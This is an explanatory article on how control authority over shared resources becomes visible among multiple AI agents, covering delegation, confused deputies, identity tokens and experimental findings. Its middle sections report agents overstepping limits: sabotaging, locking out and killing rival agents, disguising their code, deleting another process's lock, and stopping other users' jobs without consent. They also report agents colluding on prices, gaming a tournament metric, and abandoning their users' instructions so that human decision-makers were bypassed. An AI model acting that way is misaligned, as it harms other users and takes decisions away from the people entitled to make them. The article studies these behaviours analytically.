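# Visibility of Control Authority over Shared Resources in Multi-Agent AI Systems

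## What control authority is and what makes it visible

Control authority is the recognised right to decide on and carry out changes to a resource. When several AI agents work on the same server, codebase, database or budget, that right may belong to one of them, to several, to a person who has to approve each change, or to nobody in particular. Control authority is visible when the people and agents it concerns can find out who holds it, who is using it now and who used it earlier. Computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem since time-sharing systems first let many people use one machine. AI agents make the problem harder because they act quickly, choose their own methods and can pass work to one another.

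Agents can end up sharing a resource without anyone planning it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, which found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. Agents that serve different people in the same organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The consultations covered a selection of firms in mid-2026, so they show early practice but not how common such interactions are.

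### The basic terms

An agent here means a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. The loop makes agents useful because they can try another route when one fails, but it also means that a refusal at one point does not always end the attempt.

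A shared resource is anything that more than one agent can read, change or use up, including files and budgets. An agent that spends the last of the month's cloud allowance leaves none for the other agents, even if it never touches their work.

A principal is whoever holds authority and answers for its use. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Current authors disagree about who qualifies. Reid and colleagues use the word only for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, a framework for measuring how agent systems distribute authority, also count agents, provided that each agent's contribution can be attributed to it. The wider sense is the practical one, since agents now hold their own permissions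 and assign work to other agents. But naming an agent as the principal does not identify anyone who can explain the decision or pay for the damage, so the chain of authority still has to lead to a person or an organisation.

A permission is a system rule that allows a named identity to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading or deleting a file. Permissions often don't match control authority. A contractor whose account nobody closed may still have permission to delete the customer database, though no one in the company would say he has the authority. The database's owner may have full authority but be unable to act until an administrator changes a setting.

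Delegation is passing a task, with some authority to do it, from one principal to another. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work and instructions to another, but what happens to the authority is less clear. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether delegation from one agent to another carries the first agent's authority, the receiving agent's own, or neither, and finds no widely deployed system that fully resolves this.

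### One cluster, three agents

Suppose a company runs its online shop on a cluster of forty servers, and three teams have each set up an agent to work on the cluster. The release team's deployment agent installs new software versions and starts spare servers during each installation. The finance team's cost-cutting agent shuts down idle servers. The reliability team's repair agent restarts servers that have stopped responding.

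A deployment agent starts ten spare servers for a release. A cost-cutting agent finds them idle and shuts them down. A repair agent finds them unresponsive and restarts them, and the cost-cutting agent finds them idle again. The release fails, even though all three agents stayed within their permissions and did what their teams had asked.

The engineer woken by the alarm wants to know who may change the cluster, who is changing it now, and who changed it earlier and on whose behalf. These questions correspond roughly to authorisation, oversight and attribution, which Reid and colleagues treat as separate parts of governance. The first answer comes from a rule, the second from the present state of the system, and the third from a record of the past, and a company can have any one of these without the others.

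An access list may show exactly who is allowed to change the cluster. Here, it gives all three agents permission to start and stop servers. But if the teams let their agents log in through one shared account for convenience, the live display and the log show only that account, not which agent acted. The access list can also be misleading about who has authority. If the deployment agent can edit it, the list shows who may change the cluster now but not who could add themselves later.

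Or the company may know who is changing the cluster now, because a lock file, which marks the cluster as taken, names the repair agent as the holder. But nobody has written down whether the repair agent may take the lock in the middle of a release. When the agent finishes, it deletes the file, which is the only record of its work on the cluster.

In another case, the log may clearly show that at 02:10 the cost-cutting agent stopped ten servers under a standing instruction from the finance director, even though the company never decided whether the director was entitled to give that instruction for servers in a release. And if the engineers read the log each morning, it does not help them at 02:10.

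A clear signal that another party holds a resource does not always stop an agent from interfering with it. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that needed a resource another task already held. In its default condition, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, yet they frequently interfered anyway. In one case, an agent using Git, the version-control program, found a lock file belonging to another process that was still running, deleted the lock and took over the operation. Better signals might help in the remaining third of runs, where agents did not explicitly recognise the conflict. Where agents recognised the conflict and interfered anyway, they needed a rule they would follow or a barrier they could not remove.

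### Unclear and contested authority

Authority is unclear when no rule exists, or when a rule exists but those who need it cannot see it. At the example company, perhaps nobody has decided whether a release takes priority over saving money. Or perhaps the release team's handbook forbids shutdowns during a release, but the finance team's agent has never had access to it. The company would need to make a rule in the first case and publish the existing one in the second.

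A system can also report that a rule is in force when it is not. Tallam describes such a fault in a business AI platform in production. When a user entered a shared workspace, the software was supposed to tie the session to that workspace's permissions. Sometimes this step failed but the software still returned a success code, so the user's later actions ran without the workspace's limits. No attacker was involved, and Tallam attributes the platform's faults to ordinary decisions by competent engineers. The evidence comes from one platform, but it shows why a status message is weaker proof of authority than a check at the moment of action.

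Authority is contested, rather than unclear, when two valid claims conflict. For example, the release team has an approved window from two to four in the morning, and the finance team has a mandate from the board to keep spending under a ceiling. Both rules are written down and everybody can read them. A simple test for telling the two conditions apart is to show all the rules to all the parties. If the disagreement goes away, the authority was unclear, but if it remains, the authority is contested and someone has to rank the claims.

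Whether such a person exists depends on whom the agents answer to. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, calls a session single-principal if all its agents are ultimately accountable to the same principal, who can decide any dispute. In a multi-principal session, at least two independent principals have their own agents, none has authority over the others' agents, and they have no common decision-maker. The three teams are in the easier position because they share a chief executive. Three companies renting the same cluster would need to agree beforehand on who decides disputes.

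*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, addresses the case in which one principal has authority to approve an action and another has authority to veto it. It holds that a language model must never settle such a conflict silently while the system is running. Either the designers state beforehand which claim takes precedence, or the system escalates the conflict. The framework also rejects letting agents negotiate a settlement in natural language, because nobody could audit the result. Even if a company stored the agents' messages, an auditor would have no rule to compare the outcome with. A more serious difficulty with *SARC*'s own approach is that designers can rank only the conflicts they foresee, and escalation requires someone to be available at any hour. By default, *SARC* requires all holders of a shared authority to agree. This would prevent the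 accident on the cluster, but every shutdown would need three approvals.

An agent can also create a dispute between people who had none. The scoping review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes assistants that take instructions from several people and lose track of who outranks whom. Some followed the person with less authority, and some resolved the same kind of dispute inconsistently. The review attributes this weakness to their design, which assumes a single user with final say.

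### Who needs to see authority

Other agents need the least information and need it soonest. Before it acts, the cost-cutting agent needs to know that the ten servers belong to a release, when the claim ends, and whom to ask for an exception. A machine-readable label on each server would be enough, and the agent has no use for the cluster's history.

Operators, who run the system and can step in, need a live view of its activity and a way to stop what they see. Reid and colleagues point out that actions and messages multiply with the number of agents, so a person soon can't follow a display of everything. Operators also need to know what a stop will affect. If a supervisor agent has divided its task among subagents, stopping the supervisor may leave the subagents running where the operator can't see them.

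The owner of a resource has less urgent questions. The head of the team responsible for the cluster wants to know which principals hold permissions over it, who granted those permissions, and how to revoke them. She also needs to know what several agents could do together, since an agent that may request a shutdown and another that may approve it can together stop every server in the cluster.

Outside investigators, such as auditors, regulators or a customer's lawyers, arrive after the event and usually cannot query the live system. According to Tallam, a record must let them reconstruct who started the work and what authority that person held at the time, which agent delegated to which and with what authority, which agent used which resource and when, and which results went into the final output. They must be able to judge from the record whether each access was authorised when it happened,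 without rerunning the work or looking up current permissions. Today's access list does not show what the cost-cutting agent was allowed to do last March. If the agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation is likely to hold the whole record.

### Roots in computer security

Much of the vocabulary comes from the designers of time-sharing systems, who faced a version of these problems. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for the case in which a principal with access to an object authorises another principal to use it.

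The principle of least privilege, which dates from the same period, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. It is mainly meant to limit damage, but it also helps visibility, because when fewer programs and users hold a permission, there are fewer to check when something goes wrong. If the finance team's agent had been permitted to stop only servers that had been idle for a full day, the night's loop could not have started. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to older programs, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes and its designers cannot list in advance everything it will need.

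Separation of duty requires more than one participant for a sensitive task, so that nobody can both request and approve a payment, for example. The idea entered the computer security debate largely through a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson. They argued that research had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected the commercial interest in integrity, meaning control over who may change data and how. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions (changes only through approved procedures) and an audit trail.

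Chen and colleagues illustrate the principle with a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, the bank's system cannot pay. If the case handler has direct access, it can pay alone. If the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the system can still pay, but only when both take part. Adding a second agent that can pay on its own would not separate the authority, because both agents would hold it in full.

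A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, which happened about eleven years earlier at the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates code, had a licence to write files in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

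Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Under that scheme, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file to name it as a target.

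Between agents, the trick takes only a message. Reid and colleagues describe an agent without a permission persuading an agent that has it to act, because the second agent believes the request is authorized. On the cluster, the cost-cutting agent may not have permission to stop the database server, so it tells the repair agent that the server is faulty and asks for it to be removed. The repair agent complies. The access list was correct and the log shows which agent acted, but the finance team does not appear in the log unless the request was also recorded.

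Preventing or untangling a case like this takes several mechanisms. Identities link each action to an agent and to the people it answers to. Permissions set limits, and a reference monitor, a component outside the agent, checks each action against them before it takes effect, though what agents can bring about in practice may differ from what the permissions allow. Delegation rules govern what authority passes at a handoff, usually by attenuation, which means each recipient gets the same authority or less. Locks and leases (claims that expire unless the holder renews them) determine which agent may use a resource at a given time. Audit records preserve what happened and under which permission, and attribution methods use them to find the agent that caused a failure. Registers shared by several organisations extend these functions to agents that no single company controls.

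## What agents do when nobody has said who controls the resource

Agents that find no rule, owner or lock on a resource have to settle among themselves who controls it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes in detail how they do so, based on experiments the company ran on its own Claude models.

### Three agents and one backend

In the experiment closest to this question, researchers ran three copies of one model as agents, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine ran a web service's backend, written in Python. The researchers told one agent to convert the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

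At most one of the agents could finish its assignment, because there was only one backend to convert. All the models quickly assumed that somebody was impeding them on purpose. To sabotage one another's work and protect their own, they disabled rivals' accounts, ran programs that kept shutting rivals' programs down, and disguised their own code as another agent's. They were right that others were undoing their work but wrong about the reason, so their belief was not entirely the delusion that the headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* suggests.

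The disguises also made a list of running programs an unreliable guide to who controlled the backend, because one agent's program could pass for another's. An operator who logged in halfway through would have seen three accounts, several misleading names and a service that kept changing language.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access to the machine. It ended by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, which left the backend to the one that persisted. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. In the remaining runs, time ran out before the agents settled the conflict.

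With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and these two models left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

In many of the successful runs, agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They wrote apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. *SARC* prescribes asking for human intervention in conflicts that designers have not ranked in advance, but these agents did so only after the sabotage.

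In a number of runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents made a truce only after one of them had locked the others out by force and the lockout had been undone. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. The 98% therefore describes how runs ended, and an agent may have behaved badly for an hour beforehand. On the example company's cluster, a repair agent that locked out the deployment agent for twenty minutes at night could ruin the release even if it later gave back access.

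Agents could recognise that locking out the others was drastic and still consider it. One Mythos Preview agent noted that its root access (full administrative control of the machine) let it cut off the other two agents. It called this very aggressive and possibly harmful to "real colleagues", then weighed it against an endless fight that would make the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

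*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary published three days after the study, objects that a truce between the agents is not a success for the people who sent them. At least two of the three users had to go without the language they had asked for, whatever the agents agreed. When the agents stopped and called for a person, someone with authority could still choose the language. In some runs, however, the agents chose it themselves.

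### Contests for ownership

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents proposed and held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest or otherwise best-performing application. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would favour Rust while looking neutral to the other agents. It described its proposal as self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded ownership of the codebase and stopped following their users' instructions.

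The contest had merits as a procedure between equals. The agents agreed on a measure they could all verify, the losers kept their word, and the contest was better than hours of sabotage. But no user had agreed that performance should decide the matter. The user who wanted Go may have wanted it because her engineers know Go, in which case speed was the wrong thing to measure.

The agents also had no authority to settle the question with a tournament. Each had been sent to carry out a migration, which did not give it the right to choose the backend's language or to hand that choice to another agent. That decision belonged to the three users or to a manager they shared, and the tournament bypassed them all. The record would look tidy, with a test result, a winner and the consent of all three agents, but an auditor would find no person in it who had approved the outcome.

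A temporary settlement is defensible because nobody may be available to approve anything at that hour, and users can reverse a bad result in the morning. The defence would be stronger if the agents had kept the other versions, reported the contest to all three users and treated the result as provisional. Anthropic describes the losers as giving up ownership, and treats the episodes as an example of agents gaining autonomy by reducing human oversight.

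Agents also settled matters among themselves in a simulated market. Three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings board. The agreement helped the sellers and hurt their customers, whereas the tournament hurt two of the agents' own users. The use of the listings board complicates the case for making shared resources more visible, because a display that helps agents avoid a collision can also help them reach an agreement that no one intended.

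### An accidental turf war

Anthropic writes that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the backend experiment, but does not identify the case. A likely candidate appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months earlier. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started them in the same working directory. They then shared files, tools and a limit on the number of requests.

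Many of the agents killed other agents sharing their resources and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They used disguised names and decoys, much as the agents in the later experiment did. Some of their evasions were based on the mistaken belief that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping them, when it was other agents that were stopping them. A list of who else was using the directory might have corrected that mistake, but the agents still would not have known which of them should leave.

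Nobody had designed this conflict or given the agents incompatible goals, so it is a useful check on the experiment. They could all have solved their problems if the software had started them in separate directories. But this is a single case, and Anthropic calls such turf wars very rare in the internal traffic it monitors, rarer than other misbehaviour that it found in less than 0.01% of completions. Most completions presumably come from agents that don't share a workspace, however. Estimating how often agents fight when they do share one would require a rate calculated only over shared workspaces.

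### Competition without sabotage

Agents can make a shared resource useless without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. To get their jobs through, they set up programs that contacted the system thirty times a second. An agent that asked less often would only have lost its chance to the others. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

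Anthropic suspects that similarity between agents makes this kind of failure worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one chooses poorly, many probably will. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, all the agents chose betrayal at the same time even though they could talk. In an early version of a software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work in the shared repository the same name. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the model and on the agents' instructions and motives. Leases or assigned turns would address the queueing problem more directly.

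The same software project also tested whether putting an agent in charge helps. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and another named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad with every prompt.

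This is weak evidence against naming a leader. The games were bad partly because the models had poor taste in games, which no chain of command would fix. Anthropic also averages its coordination figures over all the prompts, so they do not show whether having a chief reduced the number of conflicting changes. Finally, the chief's position came from the prompt, and Anthropic mentions no special rights over the repository that would have let the chief enforce an assignment.

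According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents perform worse than their most capable member, even when told who the expert is. They tend to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams do worse. Those teams were forming opinions rather than changing a resource, but a chief would also have little control over a resource if agents treated its instructions as one opinion among eighty.

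Agents can also spend too long deciding who is responsible. *50 ИИ-агентов попытались построить цивилизацию в Minecraft, но увязли в бюрократии* (2026), a Russian news report, describes fifty agents that the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs placed in the video game Minecraft. Four of the agents took eleven minutes to choose which of them would fertilise a single block of wheat. This is an anecdote from a game, but it shows how agents can lose time by negotiating ownership for every job. For trivial jobs, it is better to have a default owner than to discuss who should do the work.

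### Avoiding conflict by dividing the files

The game-building agents' behavior varied more by model than by prompt. In swarms of eighty, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposals to merge new code into the main version) and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, and Anthropic found that they did this by hardly working together.

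Anthropic measured the separation with a score for code sharing. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, other agents wrote 1 − w of it. The score is the average of 1 − w over the agent's files, where each file counts in proportion to w:

Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another has a sharing score of 0.16 / 1.2, or about 0.13. A score of zero means the agent never touched a file that others worked on, and a score near one means it mostly made small contributions to files it did not own. The median agent on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview kept very high ownership of its files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high sharing score and a high rate of merged changes.

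Dividing the files is a sensible way to avoid conflict, and it makes control easy to see because the agent that wrote a file is the one to ask about it. Most human programmers work this way to some extent. But a low number of conflicts is then poor evidence that agents know how to share, because they may have avoided conflict only by working separately, which they could not do in the backend.

Even agents with a common goal can interfere with each other when they cannot divide the work. On its engineering blog, Anthropic describes a project in which parallel agents made good progress while each could pick a different failing test. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. They received no signal that another agent was already working on the bug.

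Sharing is easiest when using a resource does not change it. In another experiment in the August post, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They coordinated through a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Independent agents with fixed assignments found 21 using 6.5 million. Roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against coordination itself. But the swarm worked for a long time without a turf war, in a task where one agent's search did not undo another's.

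### Whether news of ownership would get through

The simplest remedy for these conflicts is to tell the agents who owns what. In practice, an agent may learn this from another agent rather than from the owner. Two of Anthropic's experiments bear on whether the information would reach the recipients and whether they would judge it correctly.

In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about things it could not observe, such as which route to take, relying on four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The researchers never warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the informants' reports overlapped, so it could in principle detect the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that falsely claimed to own a server could expect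 the Sonnet models to believe it some of the time.

In the opposite failure, one agent knew something important and the group did not act on it. The researchers had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. Single agents that had all the facts scored near 100%. If only the deployment agent has read that ten spare servers belong to a release, it may not mention this, or the other agents may not act on it.

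Neither experiment involved ownership, so both are evidence only about how information reaches agents. They suggest that a notice attached to the resource, where every agent will read it, is safer than one that has to pass through a conversation.

### How far the backend experiment can be generalised

The researchers gave three agents assignments that could not all succeed, so their runs cannot be used to estimate how often agents fight in companies. They also gave the agents the power to remove one another's access, which an agent needs to settle a dispute by locking the others out. Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents had narrower permissions. Agents that could only propose changes might have flooded a reviewer with proposals instead.

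All three agents in each run were copies of the same model, which probably affects the truce rate because such copies behave alike. Three copies of Mythos 5 that all lean towards a truce will agree easily, but one copy that meets two agents inclined to use force may find it harder to reach one. Agents from different companies would also have different instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects behaviour to vary more outside the laboratory.

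Most importantly for the visibility of control, Anthropic reports no condition in which the agents knew who owned the backend, so the experiment shows how a conflict can unfold when ownership is invisible, but not that the invisibility caused it. It would be easy to add a condition with the same assignments and a file on the backend containing the owner's name and contact details. If the sabotage stopped, ignorance was the main cause. If it continued, the agents would resemble those in *ClashBench* that recognised another task's claim and interfered anyway.

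ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, calls the experiment a clear case study of what may happen when agents have conflicting instructions and no strict behavioural controls. Strict controls are a reasonable precaution, but the experiment had no comparison group with such controls, so it cannot show how much they would help.

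*AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, a security blog post, proposes a simpler measure in which operators tell each agent that others may be using the resource for legitimate reasons, and that it should respond to an unexpected change by checking with them rather than attacking. This addresses the agents' first mistake, which is assuming hostility. The post's evidence comes from a different problem, where a one-line warning sharply reduced the spread of harmful content between agents. The measure also leaves open which agent should give way when all of them have legitimate reasons to use the resource.

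### When agents know the priorities

A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested something closer to that last point. The researchers gave simulated users their own agents and had the agents share a resource. Lampinen works at Anthropic and the other two did the research through its fellowship programme, so the study is not an independent check on the company, but it also covers models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Its 77 scenarios involve milder conflicts than the backend did, with room for compromise. The researchers compared each team of agents with a single coordinating agent that served all the users.

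In one environment, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles the passivity in the backend experiment, but here no conflict came before it.

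Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. The exact rates are uncertain because a Claude model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them, so a company that measures only total output could end up rewarding agents for overstepping their authority.

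The researchers also tested teams with a lead agent, which had no jobs of its own and was told to get the most value out of the budget. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Claude teams of every size did better with either kind of lead than without one. This contrasts with the result for the chief executive in the game-building swarms, perhaps because the lead had a measurable goal and only had to decide whose jobs should go first.

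Sometimes the agents needed a rule for setting priorities more than they needed a leader. In another environment, four users wanted their code changes merged before a release deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. The researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead announce which change to drop. Without the lead, Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. With new instructions, including one to book urgent patients only for same-day visits, the teams did better than the coordinator.

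| Shared resource | What the researchers added | Opus 5, before and after | Sonnet 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release queue (share of best possible value) | Priority order, and a lead that drops the last change | 81% → 97% | 78% → 97% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | Instructions on booking and on using information from other callers | 70.5% → 95.3% | 65.3% → 91.8% |
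| Group order (failed episodes that succeed when rerun) | Only a lead may check out | 45.5% → 47.4% | 30.3% → 29.4% |
| Group order (failed episodes that succeed when rerun) | No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 45.5% → 73.1% | 30.3% → 62.3% |

The release-queue result rests on only five episodes in each of three scenarios, and the group orders show that naming a leader does not always help. In the group orders, agents shared a food cart or a booking, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Giving a lead agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference, because the lead could still place the order before it had seen the request. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to whichever agent checked out, but in a third to a half of cases the request had not yet reached that agent's working context. Blocking the checkout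 until the agent had read its messages worked much better. Paliskara and colleagues also tried written house rules against overriding other users and checking out early. The Claude teams improved, but they still performed well below the coordinator and continued to override one another.

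## Identifying an agent and the people it answers to

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it somebody's login. An engineer on the example company's finance team could paste her own password into the cost-cutting agent's settings, and the agent could start that afternoon without its own account. When it stops ten servers at 02:10, the cluster's log shows her name, as it would if she had stopped them herself. Nobody reading the log can tell whether she gave the order, the agent followed an instruction she wrote in March, or a thief used her password. The company also can't block the agent without blocking her, because both use the same password.

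NIST, the American standards agency, warned about this practice in August 2026 in a post titled *Back to the Future*. It regards agents that consumers send to businesses as the harder case. A business has little or no control over such an agent's identity and may struggle to tell it from a human, especially if the user has shared credentials that let the agent impersonate them. For example, a bank that receives the right password from an agent will record that the customer logged in.

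The confusion has legal consequences in financial transactions and medical data sharing, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade-press account of the post. NIST also warns about agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account. Such an agent can act as the user without anyone handing over a password, and the company has trouble listing it in a central directory. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's wider complaint that shortcuts such as credential sharing bring back weaknesses that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

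### A token that names both the user and the agent

The agent can instead log in as itself and carry proof that a person authorised it. That proof is usually a token, a short digital document that a login service signs and a program presents in place of a password. A calendar app that reads a user's appointments already works this way under OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another. For the cost-cutting agent, the procedure would run as follows:

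1. The agent proves its own identity to the company's login service, using a credential that it shares with no person and no other agent.
2. The finance director logs in to the same service, which shows her what the agent wants to do, and she agrees.
3. The login service, known as the issuer, writes a token that names both the director and the agent, limits what the agent may do and for how long, and signs it with a private key.
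4. The agent sends the token to the cluster with each request.
5. The cluster checks the signature and the expiry time. It then checks whether the director may stop servers, whether she has authorised the agent to do so, and whether the company allows this agent to do it at all.

In simplified form, the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "sub":   "finance-director",
  "act":   { "sub": "cost-cutting-agent-07" },
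  "aud":   "server-cluster",
  "scope": "list-servers stop-idle-servers",
  "exp":   "02:30"
}
```

The first "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the user whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the resource that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time. If the company runs several copies of the agent, the number in the agent's name distinguishes them.

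With impersonation, the issuer leaves out the "act" field. The cluster receives a valid token for the finance director, and nothing in the token shows that an agent sent it. The issuer may keep its own record of which agent asked for the token, but an engineer investigating the cluster would have to know to look there.

| | Shared password | Impersonation token | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
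| Name in the cluster's log | Director | Director | Director and agent |
| When access ends | When someone changes the password | At the expiry time | At the expiry time |
| Can the issuer limit the agent to some operations? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the cluster refuse the agent but accept the director? | No | No | Yes |

Because the cluster has both names, it can apply rules to each. The company might let the director stop any server but forbid every agent to stop a database server, and the cluster could enforce both rules on the same request. This works only if the cluster reads the "act" field. Older software that checks only the user would accept the token and log the director alone, which turns delegation back into impersonation without any error message. A token can also list a chain of agents, but narrowing their authority at each handoff requires further rules.

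Tokens can be stolen, and an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. DPoP, a defence that @IT describes, ties the token to a key that stays with the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can create new tokens with correct signatures. A correct signature therefore shows only that someone used the issuer's key, though that is normally the issuer. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that NIST and the American cybersecurity agency CISA finished their guidance on protecting tokens in September 2026. It cites an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen key to forge tokens and read government email, taking more than 60,000 messages from one agency.

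### Proposals and standards

Most of the parts for such a scheme existed before agents did. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that websites use to identify who has logged in. Under the proposal, a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions its actions require. The credential would contain the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and a signature.

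South and colleagues object that current ways of limiting an agent are one-sided. A user can tell an agent to stay within a budget, and the company running it can block certain websites, but the service the agent contacts isn't told about either limit. In their hypothetical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having a doctor's full abilities and sends it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had included the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

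In this example, the agent's identity helps prevent an error as well as assign blame afterwards. It also requires somebody to describe the agent's abilities truthfully and update the description whenever the underlying model changes. The link to a human can also be weak. South and colleagues would accept an email account, a stronger form of digital identity or a company user account as that link, but anyone can open an email account in a minute, so the name it provides hardly identifies a person to hold responsible.

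Both parties to a conversation may need to prove who they are. In another of their examples, a hospital's agent submits a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. If the agents don't verify each other's identity, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid claims because it doubts where they come from.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), published by the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the resource and the user is present while the agent works. They may fall short when the agent crosses into another organisation, works unattended for long periods, or serves several people at once. The cost-cutting agent, for instance, works at night, when the director is asleep and the token she approved in the evening may have expired.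 The company then needs a way to renew the token without giving the agent more access than the job requires.

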